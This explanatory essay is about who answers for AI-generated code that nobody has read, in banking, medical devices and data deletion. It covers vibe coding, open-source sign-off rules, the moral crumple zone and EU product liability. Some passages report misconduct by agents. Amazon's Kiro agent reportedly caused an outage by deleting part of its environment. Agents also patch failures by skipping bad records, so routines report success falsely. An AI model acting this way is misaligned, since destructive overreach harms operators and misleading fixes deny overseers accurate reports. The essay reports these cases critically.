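# Who answers for software that nobody fully understands: AI-generated code in banks, medical devices and data deletion

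## How software comes to be shipped without being understood

AI-generated code is program text that a language model wrote, whether or not a person then read or edited it. Much of it now comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with little human input. Firms build it into products that other people depend on, and some of it goes live before any employee has read it. When such code fails, someone has to explain the failure, repair it and perhaps pay for it. For most of the history of computing, the obvious person to ask was the programmer who wrote the faulty part. There is no such programmer for unread code, meaning code in use that no person has written, read or reviewed.

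### From request to release

Most professional software changes in small steps. For example, a bank may want to move its daily cut-off for outgoing payments from 17:00 to 18:00. Someone in the payments department asks for the change. An analyst or developer turns the request into a specification, a statement of what the software must and must not do. In this case, payments that arrive after 18:00 must wait until the next working day, and no payment may go out twice. A developer edits a private copy of the program and submits a "pull request", a proposal to merge the edit into the shared version. In code review, a colleague reads the lines that differ (the "diff"), asks questions, and approves the change or sends it back. Automated tests run the program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Then the bank releases the new version and watches for problems.

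A manager sets the developer's and reviewer's deadlines and decides how much time there is for checking. The firm runs or sells the software and signs the contracts. A regulator licenses the firm or the product, and the user bears the consequences without having seen any of this. Coding agents have added another party, the tool maker, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, whose product may now do the developer's editing, write the tests and comment on the diff. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (De La Cruz, 2026) examines talks, essays and posts by prominent engineers alongside the research literature. It describes a division of labour in which people state goals and limits and judge the evidence, while agents produce and repair the code.

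People in the middle of this chain can stop checking the code without anything visibly breaking. An approval looks the same in the records whether the reviewer spent an hour or four seconds on the diff.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Accountability is the duty to explain what one did and to bear the consequences if it was wrong. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit, and it usually depends on what a person knew or should have known, and on what they could have done about it.

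After a single accident, the duty to compensate, the duty to explain and the blame can fall on different parties. Suppose the code for a bank's new cut-off sends four thousand payments twice. The bank may owe compensation even if everyone on its staff was careful. The head of payments may have to explain the fault to the regulator, though she has never read the code. The reviewer who approved the diff without opening it may deserve most of the blame but face no legal action.

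Unread code makes accountability especially difficult, because a large part of accountability is being able to explain what was done. The developer Simon Willison, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), points out that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, unlike a human team, has no professional reputation to lose and "can't take accountability for what it's done". Feng, Santos, Damevski and Sarma (2026), in *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver*, distinguish access to code (the ability to produce it) from control (the ability to inspect, maintain and govern it). They argue that AI has spread access widely while control may be concentrating among fewer people, and that it is harder to tell who is accountable when people have only partly inspected a program. They draw on a single expert panel held at Oregon State University in April 2026, so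 this is informed opinion, and they do not claim that it generalises.

### Code that AI wrote, and AI inside the product

A pacemaker manufacturer could use AI in two different ways. It could have a coding agent write the routine that decides when to send a pulse to the heart. The finished routine is ordinary code that gives the same pulse for the same inputs, and the device contains no language model. Or the manufacturer could put a trained model in the device to classify heart rhythms. The device's behaviour would then depend on numerical weights that no engineer can read line by line.

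Most rules with "AI" in their name cover models that run inside products and services. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on those who supply and use AI systems, which it defines by their capacity to infer from inputs how to produce outputs. A coding agent fits that definition, but a fixed payment routine written by the agent does not, because the routine infers nothing when it runs. AI-generated code is therefore mostly governed by older rules about payments, medical devices and personal data, which apply to the finished program whether a person or an AI wrote it. Some products contain both AI systems and fixed code, and a firm may then have to satisfy both sets of rules.

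### What it is to understand a program

People can understand a program to different degrees. A bank's head of payments knows that the program should hold late payments until morning. A developer may also know how each part works, and can point to the lines that compare the arrival time with the cut-off. A deeper understanding includes knowing why the original developers built it that way, such as why the cut-off check comes before the fraud check, and what would go wrong if somebody swapped them.

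The classic account of this deepest kind of understanding is the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur held that programming mainly produces a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone who has the theory of a program can say what each part of the text corresponds to in the world and why it is written as it is, and can respond sensibly when somebody wants the program to do something new.

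Naur's argument depends mostly on the last of these abilities. To fit a new demand into an old program, the programmer has to see how the demand resembles things the program already does. Naur thought that people recognise such resemblances much as they recognise faces or tunes, without criteria they could write down. If so, no document can hold the whole theory.

His evidence was two stories from practice. In one, a team he calls group B set out to extend a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) that group A had written. Group B had the annotated program text, long written discussions of the design, and group A's personal advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, and it overlooked features that the documentation discussed at length. Group A spotted the problems at once and offered simple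 fixes. Other programmers later worked on the compiler without group A, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless, though it was still visible. The other story concerns an industrial monitoring system of some 200,000 lines. The producer's fault-finders had worked with the system for years and relied almost entirely on memory and the annotated program text. Programmers at the customers' sites, who had the documentation and full guidance, regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

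Naur concluded that a program lives as long as a team that has its theory is in charge of it, and dies when that team breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He called it "strictly impossible" to recover a theory from documents alone, and advised new teams to throw away the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

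Two anecdotes are not enough to prove impossibility, and group B did eventually get a working compiler. But the compiler's later history gives fairly good support to the milder claim that the reasons behind a design are mostly in people's heads and are lost when those people leave.

None of this requires one person to understand everything. Large systems have long been too big for that, and Naur himself discusses one that employed 500 programmers. Developers have always built on parts they have never read. Willison recalls that, as an engineering manager, he would use another team's image-resizing service by relying on its documentation and would read the code only if something went wrong. This was tolerable because each part had, or had once had, somebody who held its theory.

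Code that an agent wrote and nobody read was never alive in Naur's sense. The person who prompted the agent knows what the code should do, and may know nothing more. Someone can ask an agent why a given line is there, and the answer may well be right. But an agent in a new session works only from the text and any notes left by an earlier session, so it is in roughly the same position as group B without group A's help. Current models read 200,000 lines far faster than group B could, and they may be better at rebuilding a theory than Naur thought people could be. Even then, the firm would be relying on an explanation that none of its staff could check from their own knowledge.

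### Vibe coding and dark code

In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for programming without reading the code. He wrote that you "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change the model proposed, no longer read the diffs, and pasted error messages back in until they went away. When the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes. He recommended this for throwaway weekend projects.

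The phrase "vibe coding" soon spread to any use of AI in programming, and several developers tried to narrow its meaning. Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, reserved the term for building software with a language model without reviewing the code it writes. His rule for serious work was to commit no code that he could not explain to somebody else. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, makes the same distinction and uses "agentic programming" for when people let models write all their code but still review it and care about its structure. By this strict definition, vibe coding appeared uncommon among professionals. Gradient Institute cites a 2025 survey by the programmers' forum Stack Overflow in which nearly 77% of developers said it was not part of their professional work.

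The line has not held well, even for people who helped to draw it. By May 2026 Willison was no longer reviewing every line that agents wrote for his production systems. The agents kept getting simple, familiar tasks right, so reading the code had come to seem unnecessary. He was uneasy about this and saw it as a "normalization of deviance", in which people who skip a precaution without harm come to treat skipping it as normal. He is only one developer, and a candid one, but the same thing can happen to careful developers when their tools are usually right.

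Speedscale's *Dark Code* reports that the software engineer Jouke Waleson used the term "dark code", in notes for a talk in March 2026, for software that no human has written, read or reviewed. Waleson linked it to the "dark factory", where specifications go in and agents produce the software. The name comes from plants that run with the lights off because nobody works inside. Speedscale also summarises Dan Shapiro's scale of automation, which runs from level 0, where a programmer accepts single suggestions from an autocomplete, through level 3, where people inspect the agent's output as it arrives, to the dark factory at level 5. A small team at StrongDM has already set out to build software without humans writing or reviewing the code. Most firms will acquire dark code less deliberately, through hurried approvals, and their records will name a reviewer for it.

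### How much code AI writes

The broadest recent figures come from *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Between May and July 2026, the company asked more than 15,000 professional developers how they had produced the previous month's code. On average, they attributed about 47% to agents alone, 38% to themselves with some AI help, and 27% to themselves without AI. (The averages total more than 100% because developers answered in ranges.) About 22% of developers had agents write more than four-fifths of their code, and one in five wrote nothing without AI. Developers who mainly use C and C++, the usual languages for small devices such as pacemakers, wrote 38% by hand. Java and Python developers, whose languages are common in banks and data systems, attributed about half of their code to agents.

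Google says AI wrote 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with engineers reviewing the result (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which cites the survey, notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) counted pull requests that name an agent as co-author across a million open-source repositories and found a much lower share, which rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. This count misses agents whose users didn't name them.

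All of these figures concern who wrote the code and do not measure how much of it went unread. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on that. It followed 718 firms through 300 million recorded work events and compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached finished software, because review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, describes the same shift on her team.

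So many reviewers in these firms were still reading the code, but this took a lot of time, which is itself a reason to stop. Willison estimates that a developer produced perhaps 200 lines a day before agents and produces 2,000 with them, in a process designed around the smaller number.

### Three systems in which errors last

Replacing bad code fixes the code but does not undo what it did while it was running, and in some systems that causes nearly all the harm. This holds even if agents make code so cheap that a firm can discard a bad part and have a new one the same day, much as Naur advised for dead programs.

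A settlement system completes payments and trades by moving money or securities between banks' accounts. The law fixes a moment, known as settlement finality, after which a transfer cannot be undone, so that whoever receives the money can safely pay it on. If faulty code sends a payment twice, the operator cannot reverse the second payment after that moment. The sender has to ask for the money back or sue for it, and by then the recipient may have spent it or gone bankrupt.

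A pacemaker sits under the skin of the chest and sends small electrical pulses when the heart beats too slowly. Some patients depend on it for almost every beat, and a few seconds without pulses can make them faint or kill them. Updating the software often requires each patient to visit a clinic, and the update itself carries a small risk. If an update cannot fix a fault, the patient may need surgery.

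A deletion routine finds and erases a person's data, either because the person asked or because the firm no longer has a reason to keep it. It can erase too much, in which case the records are lost unless a backup survives. It can also miss a copy in a log file, an old backup or a partner company's database. Nobody would notice this at the time, because the customer still receives a confirmation and has no way to see the remaining copy. The mistake may come to light years later, when a thief publishes the data, and correcting the routine will not retrieve the published copies.

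## The view that a named engineer must understand the code

Many experienced developers think the person recorded as merging the code should take the missing programmer's place. They would require that person to understand the change as well as if they had written it and to answer for it by name, but AI could still write nearly all of it. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask and is among the view's best-known defenders, said AI had written over 90% of one component at his new company, according to Willison (2025), in *Armin Ronacher*.

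### Knowledge and control

Blame usually depends on what a person knew or should have known, and on what they could have done about it. Philosophers call these the knowledge condition and the control condition. Both go back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, in which he excused some acts done in ignorance or under force.

When the bank's new cut-off sends payments twice, one reviewer may have spotted the fault but lacked the control to stop the release, while another had that control but lacked the knowledge to follow the code. Ignorance is a poor excuse, however, when it is the person's own doing. Aristotle pointed to laws that doubled the penalty for drunken offenders because they could have stayed sober, and a reviewer who approves a diff without opening it is in much the same position. A rule that people must understand what they merge gives knowledge and control to the same person.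 It also removes the excuse of ignorance, because anyone who merges a change has vouched for knowing what it does.

Ronacher (2026) argues in *The Final Bottleneck* that because machines cannot be accountable, "humans need to be able to understand the output of the machine". He does not think it is enough to ask the agent for an explanation after a failure. In *The Coming Loop* (2026), he writes that he wants to explain his systems under pressure "without first having to ask a clanker" (slang for an AI). The maintainer of Fastify, a web server framework, takes the same view in Adventures in Nodeland: "When I ship code, my name is on it." The maintainer fears that "I didn't review it, the AI wrote it" will become an acceptable excuse.

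Understanding the code also helps engineers debug it and notice faults before release. The engineer Addy Osmani asks how anyone on call could debug a program at two in the morning if its author cannot explain why it works. Ronacher once had an agent build a rate limiter, a component that caps how many requests each client may make. It worked, but it stored its data badly and lacked "jitter", the small random delays that keep blocked clients from all trying again at the same instant. A test with one client would not have revealed the missing jitter. Ronacher considered such faults easy to fix for someone who knows rate limiters, but dangerous otherwise.

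Teams can lose their understanding of the code without noticing. Before agents, a developer who wanted to change a colleague's storage code had to read it and ask questions, which showed them both whether they still agreed about how the system worked. Now one developer can have an agent add a new login method while another has an agent add caching, without the two ever speaking. Each change may be reasonable by itself. Ronacher (2026) observes in *The Tower Keeps Rising* that building can continue after the shared understanding has collapsed, so nobody gets a warning. The developer Florian Herrengt, quoted by Willison (2026), describes a possible outcome in which a team is on its fourth attempt to fix a bug, and the person who worked on the feature says "Let me ask Claude" when someone asks where its data comes from.

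### Answering for code without reading all of it

Nearly all developers who have written about the question agree that a human must answer for the code. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt analysed the writings and recorded work of four early users of coding agents: Ronacher, Willison, Peter Steinberger and Mitchell Hashimoto, the developer of the terminal program Ghostty. All four treated responsibility as a professional obligation that they could not hand to the agent. The researchers then surveyed developers in August and September 2026, and the 242 whose answers they kept overwhelmingly agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. The survey is weak evidence about developers in general, because the researchers recruited through personal contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of respondents who named a country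 worked in Germany.

The four disagreed more about what the obligation involves. For Willison it meant delivering code he had proven to work, and for Hashimoto it meant a final human judgment before release. Steinberger kept charge of the architecture and checked the rest selectively. A developer could meet any of these standards without reading every line.

Willison's own position has changed considerably. On 7 October 2025, in *Vibe engineering*, Willison (2025) wanted a name for the work of professionals who use AI and stay "proudly and confidently accountable" for the result. Four days later, Willison (2025) suspected that a key skill was sensing when close review was unnecessary, a thought he found "deeply uncomfortable". By August 2026, Willison (2026) was arguing that reading every line had never been the best way to check a change, and that what mattered was being able to instruct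 an agent confidently and verify the result. But he still has people examine the code when the stakes are high. When AI models found security flaws in his database tool Datasette that September, he and a colleague, Alex Garcia, spent almost a week working on and reviewing the fixes. For most flaws, one of them produced a test that exposed the problem and the other produced the repair, so both had looked at each flaw.

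Hashimoto (2026) also delegates a good deal. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, he describes giving an agent, one at a time, the tasks it will almost certainly do well while he works on something else. He learned which tasks those were by doing his own work twice, first by hand and then with an agent that could not see his solution. His trust therefore rests on knowing what a good answer looks like. He worries about junior developers, who may never acquire that knowledge.

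The demand to understand code "as if you had written it" is stricter than what several defenders of human accountability do themselves. Their shared standard is closer to understanding enough to judge the result, and reading more closely where a mistake would have serious consequences. Ronacher reads more than the others, but even he wonders whether he will still care about this in a few years.

For *Astra for Coding* (2026), Ronacher also left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to work unsupervised for 35 hours on a modified version of the Python language. It used about four billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and, in his judgment, delivered nothing of value. Parts of the program passed each other unexplained numbers, and some of the code was in a style found nowhere else in the language's code. This was a single run on an unusually hard project, though Ronacher saw similar faults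 in his everyday work with the model. If these faults are common, a firm cannot leave agents alone for a weekend and expect a reviewer to understand the result, and somebody has to steer the work so that the code stays readable.

### Sign-off in open-source projects

Open-source projects take code from strangers, so they had to turn these opinions into rules early. The best-known rules are those of Linux, whose kernel (the core of the operating system) runs most of the world's servers. Every change to the kernel carries a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. By adding it, the person certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. They do not promise that the code works or that they understand it.

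The Linux kernel's developers now require a person to take responsibility for AI-generated code. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin pressed for a written policy at a meeting of maintainers in late 2025. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, merged the policy on 10 February 2026, according to the Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst* (2026). The policy, *AI Coding Assistants*, bars AI agents from adding a sign-off line and requires the human submitter to review all the AI-generated code, sign off in their own name and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The companion *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also requires submitters to understand their entire submission and be ready to respond to reviewers.

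Maintainers have to ask questions to find out whether a submitter understands the code. A draft of the guidelines, *[PATCH] [v2] Documentation*, let maintainers reject an AI-assisted patch outright or have the submitter explain it in more detail until they felt sure that the submitter fully understood the code.

Disclosure has proved harder to enforce. The policy asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, noted in the discussion of the patch that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches. Reviewers who never see the tag have no particular reason to ask whether the submitter understands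 the code.

Ghostty's contributors must be able to explain, without AI tools, what their changes do and how they interact with the rest of the system. They may question an agent until they understand the effects of a change. Hashimoto had earlier required contributors to disclose AI use because some were submitting code they did not fully understand. In *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*, he told SpecStory that he used to get perhaps one bad pull request every six months and now got one "every other week". Google Benchmark, a library for measuring how fast code runs, has a similar rule. Its *AI usage* (2026) makes contributors fully responsible for a diff and requires them to be able to argue for it, and does not accept "AI said so" as an argument.

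Other projects no longer try to judge which contributors understand the code they submit. The version-control tool lazygit accepts no pull requests at all, according to its *Contributing* (2026). Its maintainer grants that AI-generated code is not necessarily bad, but he cannot tell whether the people who send it understand it, and he does not want to spend his time finding out. A few projects have banned AI-generated code specifically. Gentoo, a version of Linux, did so in April 2024 over copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, followed in 2025 because its developers doubted that anyone could properly certify where such code came from, an objection that applies even if the contributor understands every line.

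### Keeping unread code out of critical systems

A stricter form of the view is that critical systems should not use code that nobody understands, however well it seems to work. In May 2026, Willison said he was happy for people to vibe code a personal tool whose bugs would hurt only themselves, but called vibe coding software for others "grossly irresponsible". Under Osmani's rule, no one should merge a change that touches payments, passwords or other secrets until a person has worked through how an attacker could abuse it and a security tool has checked it.

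Ronacher sorts tasks by how long the code will last and how easily someone can check it. He is content to let agents work unattended when they translate a program into another language, run performance experiments or look for security flaws. He objects to unattended work on lasting code, especially code that handles stored data or core infrastructure, because agents tend to work around a bad record instead of preventing it.

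Suppose a deletion routine crashes whenever a customer's record has no expiry date. An agent may add a line that skips such records. The routine then reports success, but the firm keeps those customers' data for ever. The better repair is to require a date whenever a record is saved. Someone who understood the routine would probably see the difference, but someone who looked only at the error reports would think the skip had solved the problem. Ronacher complains more generally that each such patch can make a program harder to understand while making it look more robust.

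He also worries that a team that can maintain its program only with a powerful model will be in trouble if the price rises sharply or a government restricts access. A start-up might accept that risk, but the maker of a pacemaker that will stay in a patient's chest for a decade has much less reason to.

The stricter form is difficult to apply because it requires deciding which code is critical. The routine that moves payments obviously is. A log file looks like housekeeping but may hold the address of a customer who asked the firm to erase it. A firm that applies the rule only to obviously dangerous code will miss some of the places where errors persist.

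### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon may have tried a version of the sign-off rule in 2026, though the company denies it. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused several outages at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. According to the report, Kiro caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 by "deleting and then recreating" part of its environment. Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed people rather than AI, according to Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*.

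In early March 2026 Amazon's online shop failed, and customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector. Amazon attributed the failure to "a software code deployment", according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). On 10 March the *Financial Times* reported that the company had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, quotes the briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected a lot at once, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Tech Brew, CNBC reported that someone had removed the bullet point about generative AI from the document before the meeting.

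The *Financial Times* also reported an email in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the shop's technology, said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that no such requirement existed and that the meeting was a regular weekly one. It also said that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. In the AI-related incident, according to Amazon, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* quotes this explanation but treats the disputed sign-off rule as established.

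The leaked note and Amazon's statement can both be accurate, because "AI-assisted" may cover a change that an engineer made by hand on an agent's advice, without any AI-written code. The public record does not show that unread code caused the shop's outages. If Amazon's version is right, the engineer's mistake was to rely on an explanation without confirming it. Ghostty's test, whether a person can explain the change without AI, addresses that mistake directly. A senior colleague who signed off on the change might not have caught it, because code based on an outdated wiki page can look sensible in a diff. If the reports of the December incident are right, the problem was what Kiro was able to delete, and tighter permissions would have helped more than closer reading.

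A sign-off rule would also depend on people reading what they sign. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that colleagues relied on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". If that is common, requiring a second signature would not get another person to read the code.

### The moral crumple zone

A senior engineer who signs under those conditions may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over what went wrong takes the blame, which protects the technology and the firm behind it. This is the main objection to making a named engineer answer for AI-generated code.

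Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, illustrates the idea with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The automated system failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver, whose job was to watch and intervene, was streaming a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin finds the driver's inattention unsurprising, because people's attention fades when they passively monitor a system that nearly always works. In his view, a law that requires people to do what no human can reliably do in effect requires them to breach their duty.

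Unlike someone watching a road, a code reviewer has hours rather than seconds to react, and can send a change back without anyone getting hurt. But this difference shrinks as the volume of code grows. If Willison's estimate of 2,000 lines a day per developer is right, someone who reviews the work of five developers receives 10,000 lines a day, which would take nearly seventeen hours to read at ten lines a minute. Long runs of faultless changes may also dull the reviewer's attention, a possibility that experiments on code review have tested. The reviewer also did not choose the tool, the deadline or the number of agents. A firm that wanted someone to blame could get a signature for far less than a proper review would cost.

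Defenders of the view can accept all this and reply that sign-off is fair only if the person has time to read, authority to refuse and a manageable load. These requirements put the knowledge and control conditions in terms a manager can act on. Kernel maintainers come close to meeting them, since they can turn down any patch and no sales department can overrule them. Ronacher recommends limiting what comes in for review. Pi, a coding agent project he works on, automatically closes pull requests from people who are not already trusted and sometimes pauses contributions. OpenClaw, an agent project without such limits, had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026.

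Htin would make the firm legally responsible for giving overseers a real chance to do their job. He would treat it as negligent to put a person in charge of checking an AI system without designing the work around what people can do. He suggests, for example, that judges write down their own reasoning before seeing an AI's risk score. His proposals concern AI systems in use, but this one would also suit code review. A reviewer at the bank could write down how the new cut-off should treat a payment that arrives at exactly 18:00 before opening the agent's diff and its persuasive description.

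This reply means that managers have to act, because an engineer can read carefully but only managers can hire a second reviewer, postpone a release or halve the number of agents. If managers don't act, even an engineer who understands the code well fails the control condition. British bank rules already assign some duties to named senior managers for related reasons. Ronacher compares this with the mechanisation of weaving, which moved responsibility for a bad piece of cloth from the individual weaver to the factory. He thinks something similar may happen to software, but says it is not yet clear how accountability would move upwards.

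## The view that the organisation answers, whatever its staff understand

Ronacher's comparison with the weaving factory has a close counterpart in strict liability, the legal rule that a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if everyone in the factory was careful. Someone scalded when a defective new kettle bursts can claim against the manufacturer without finding out which worker fitted the faulty part. Many people think software should be no different, and that a firm that ships a program should answer for the harm it does, whether or not anybody at the firm wrote the code, read it or could explain it.

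### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 1996, long before language models could write software, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for it. She later revisited them for machine learning with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022). The first is "many hands", meaning that so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to blame any of them. The second is "bugs", which developers dismiss as unavoidable. The third is that people use the computer as a scapegoat, as if it were a moral agent. The fourth is "ownership without liability", where firms claim the rights of an owner over their software without accepting responsibility for what it does.

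All four could arise over the bank's faulty cut-off. An analyst wrote the specification, a developer prompted the agent, a colleague approved the diff and a manager set the deadline, so each can blame the others. The developer can also say that all software has bugs, or that the AI made the mistake. If the bank bought the program, the supplier's licence probably disclaims liability.

These barriers mostly make it hard to single out a person, and they matter much less for holding the firm responsible, because the firm employed or hired everyone involved. Nissenbaum's own remedies included strict liability for consumer software and for other software with a large effect on people's lives.

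In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that some machines leave nobody to hold responsible, a problem he called the responsibility gap. As summarised in *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), the gap arises when an operator cannot fully predict what a system will do, because the conditions for holding a human responsible are then not met and the machine cannot bear responsibility either. Matthias was thinking of machines that keep learning while in use, and he thought society would have to give them up or live with the gap.

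His argument suits AI inside a product better than it suits AI-generated code. A pacemaker manufacturer cannot predict which lines an agent will write, but the finished pulse routine stays the same, so the manufacturer can read it, test it for a month or throw it away. If it ships the routine unread, it has chosen its ignorance, much like Aristotle's drunken offenders. Even if the code were too complicated for anyone to follow, the manufacturer could still decide not to use it. Somebody therefore decided to take the risk, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular fault.

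Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. In the same year Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that there are four gaps. Nobody may deserve blame for a harm, nobody may be able to explain it to the people affected, officials may be unable to explain it to the public, and the people who build and use a system may not feel obliged to prevent harm. John Danaher had earlier described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but find no suitable target.

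A liability rule can solve only part of the problem. If the bank compensates the customers whose payments went out twice, they get their money back and the bank has a reason to be more careful. But the customers may still not have been told what caused the fault, and there may be no individual who deserves blame. Defenders of organisational responsibility can accept that no individual is to blame, but they should worry more about a missing explanation, because the duty to explain is half of accountability.

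### Why make a careful firm pay?

Part of the case for strict liability is fairness. The firm chose the tool, the deadline and the amount of checking, and it keeps any profit. It seems wrong for a stranger to bear the loss if the software causes harm. It also seems wrong to put the loss on a reviewer who had little say in those choices, which is the worry behind the idea of the moral crumple zone.

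The other arguments for this view are practical. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, the Californian judge Roger Traynor argued that manufacturers can foresee and guard against some hazards that the public cannot. He added that they can insure against accidents and spread the cost over all their customers, whereas an injury can ruin the person who suffers it.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on a firm's decisions. Suppose a company stores family photographs and has an agent rewrite the routine that removes expired files. If the company ships the code unread, there is a 2% chance that it will destroy photographs and cause €3 million of harm, so the expected harm is 2% of €3 million, or €60,000. A careful review with extra tests would cost €20,000 and cut the chance to 0.5%, reducing the expected harm to €15,000. The review is worth doing because it prevents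 €45,000 of expected harm. A second review at the same price might cut the chance to 0.3%, which would prevent only another €6,000 of expected harm, so the company should stop after one.

A company that never has to pay for the harm will skip both reviews. Under a negligence rule, it has to pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that skipping a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it prevents. By that test the company must do one review, and then it owes nothing if the photographs disappear anyway. Under strict liability it will also do one review, because €20,000 for the review plus €15,000 in expected compensation is less than €60,000, but it must also pay for any harm the review fails to prevent.

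This can affect whether the company ships at all. Suppose the new routine is worth €30,000 to it. Under negligence, it spends €20,000 on the review, gains €10,000 and ships, while its customers bear €15,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, shipping costs it €35,000 in all, so it keeps the old routine. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that strict liability influences how much of a risky activity firms take on, as well as how carefully they do it. That seems especially relevant to code, now that agents have made it so cheap to produce more.

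Under strict liability, courts also don't have to decide how much of a diff a reasonable reviewer would read. Experienced developers such as Willison and Ronacher disagree about this, so a judge would probably find it hard to decide.

However, a firm may find it cheaper to pay for harm than to understand its code, and strict liability allows it to do so. That may be acceptable for lost photographs with a market value, but much less so for a death, which money cannot put right. Product liability has therefore always existed alongside safety rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. The calculation also assumes that the firm will pay for all the harm it causes, but in practice it often doesn't.

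### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict liability to software by name. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither directive, so the EU corrected it in May 2026.

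Under the preamble to the European Union's directive, software counts as a product whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription service. The directive treats "mere source code" as information, so a listing of an agent's code is not a product, although the program that runs from it is. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a firm that builds such software into a commercial product still answers for any harm the software causes there.

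The manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. The definition also includes a firm that develops a product for its own use, as many banks do with their software, and it applies regardless of who or what wrote the code. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU or, if there is neither, against the company that warehoused and dispatched the product. A shop or other distributor becomes liable if it cannot name a responsible firm in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Lawyers disagree about whether the rule on components could apply to the maker of a coding tool.

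Only human beings can claim, and only for certain losses:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work

Financial losses that follow from these, such as lost wages, count too. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not.

These limits apply differently to the three systems in which errors last. If a faulty pulse routine injures a pacemaker patient, the directive applies in full. If a deletion routine erases a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of restoring them, but it may have no material loss if it can retrieve a backup for free. If the routine misses a copy and a thief later publishes it, the customer has no claim under the directive but may have one under data protection law. If a payment routine sends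 someone's money twice, the loss is purely financial, so the customer has to rely on payment law or the contract with the bank. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives an example of such a contract term, under which JPMorgan leaves the client to bear the losses an AI agent causes.

### Proving a defect in code that nobody can explain

The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is a test of how the product behaves, so a claimant can sometimes meet it without anyone examining the code.

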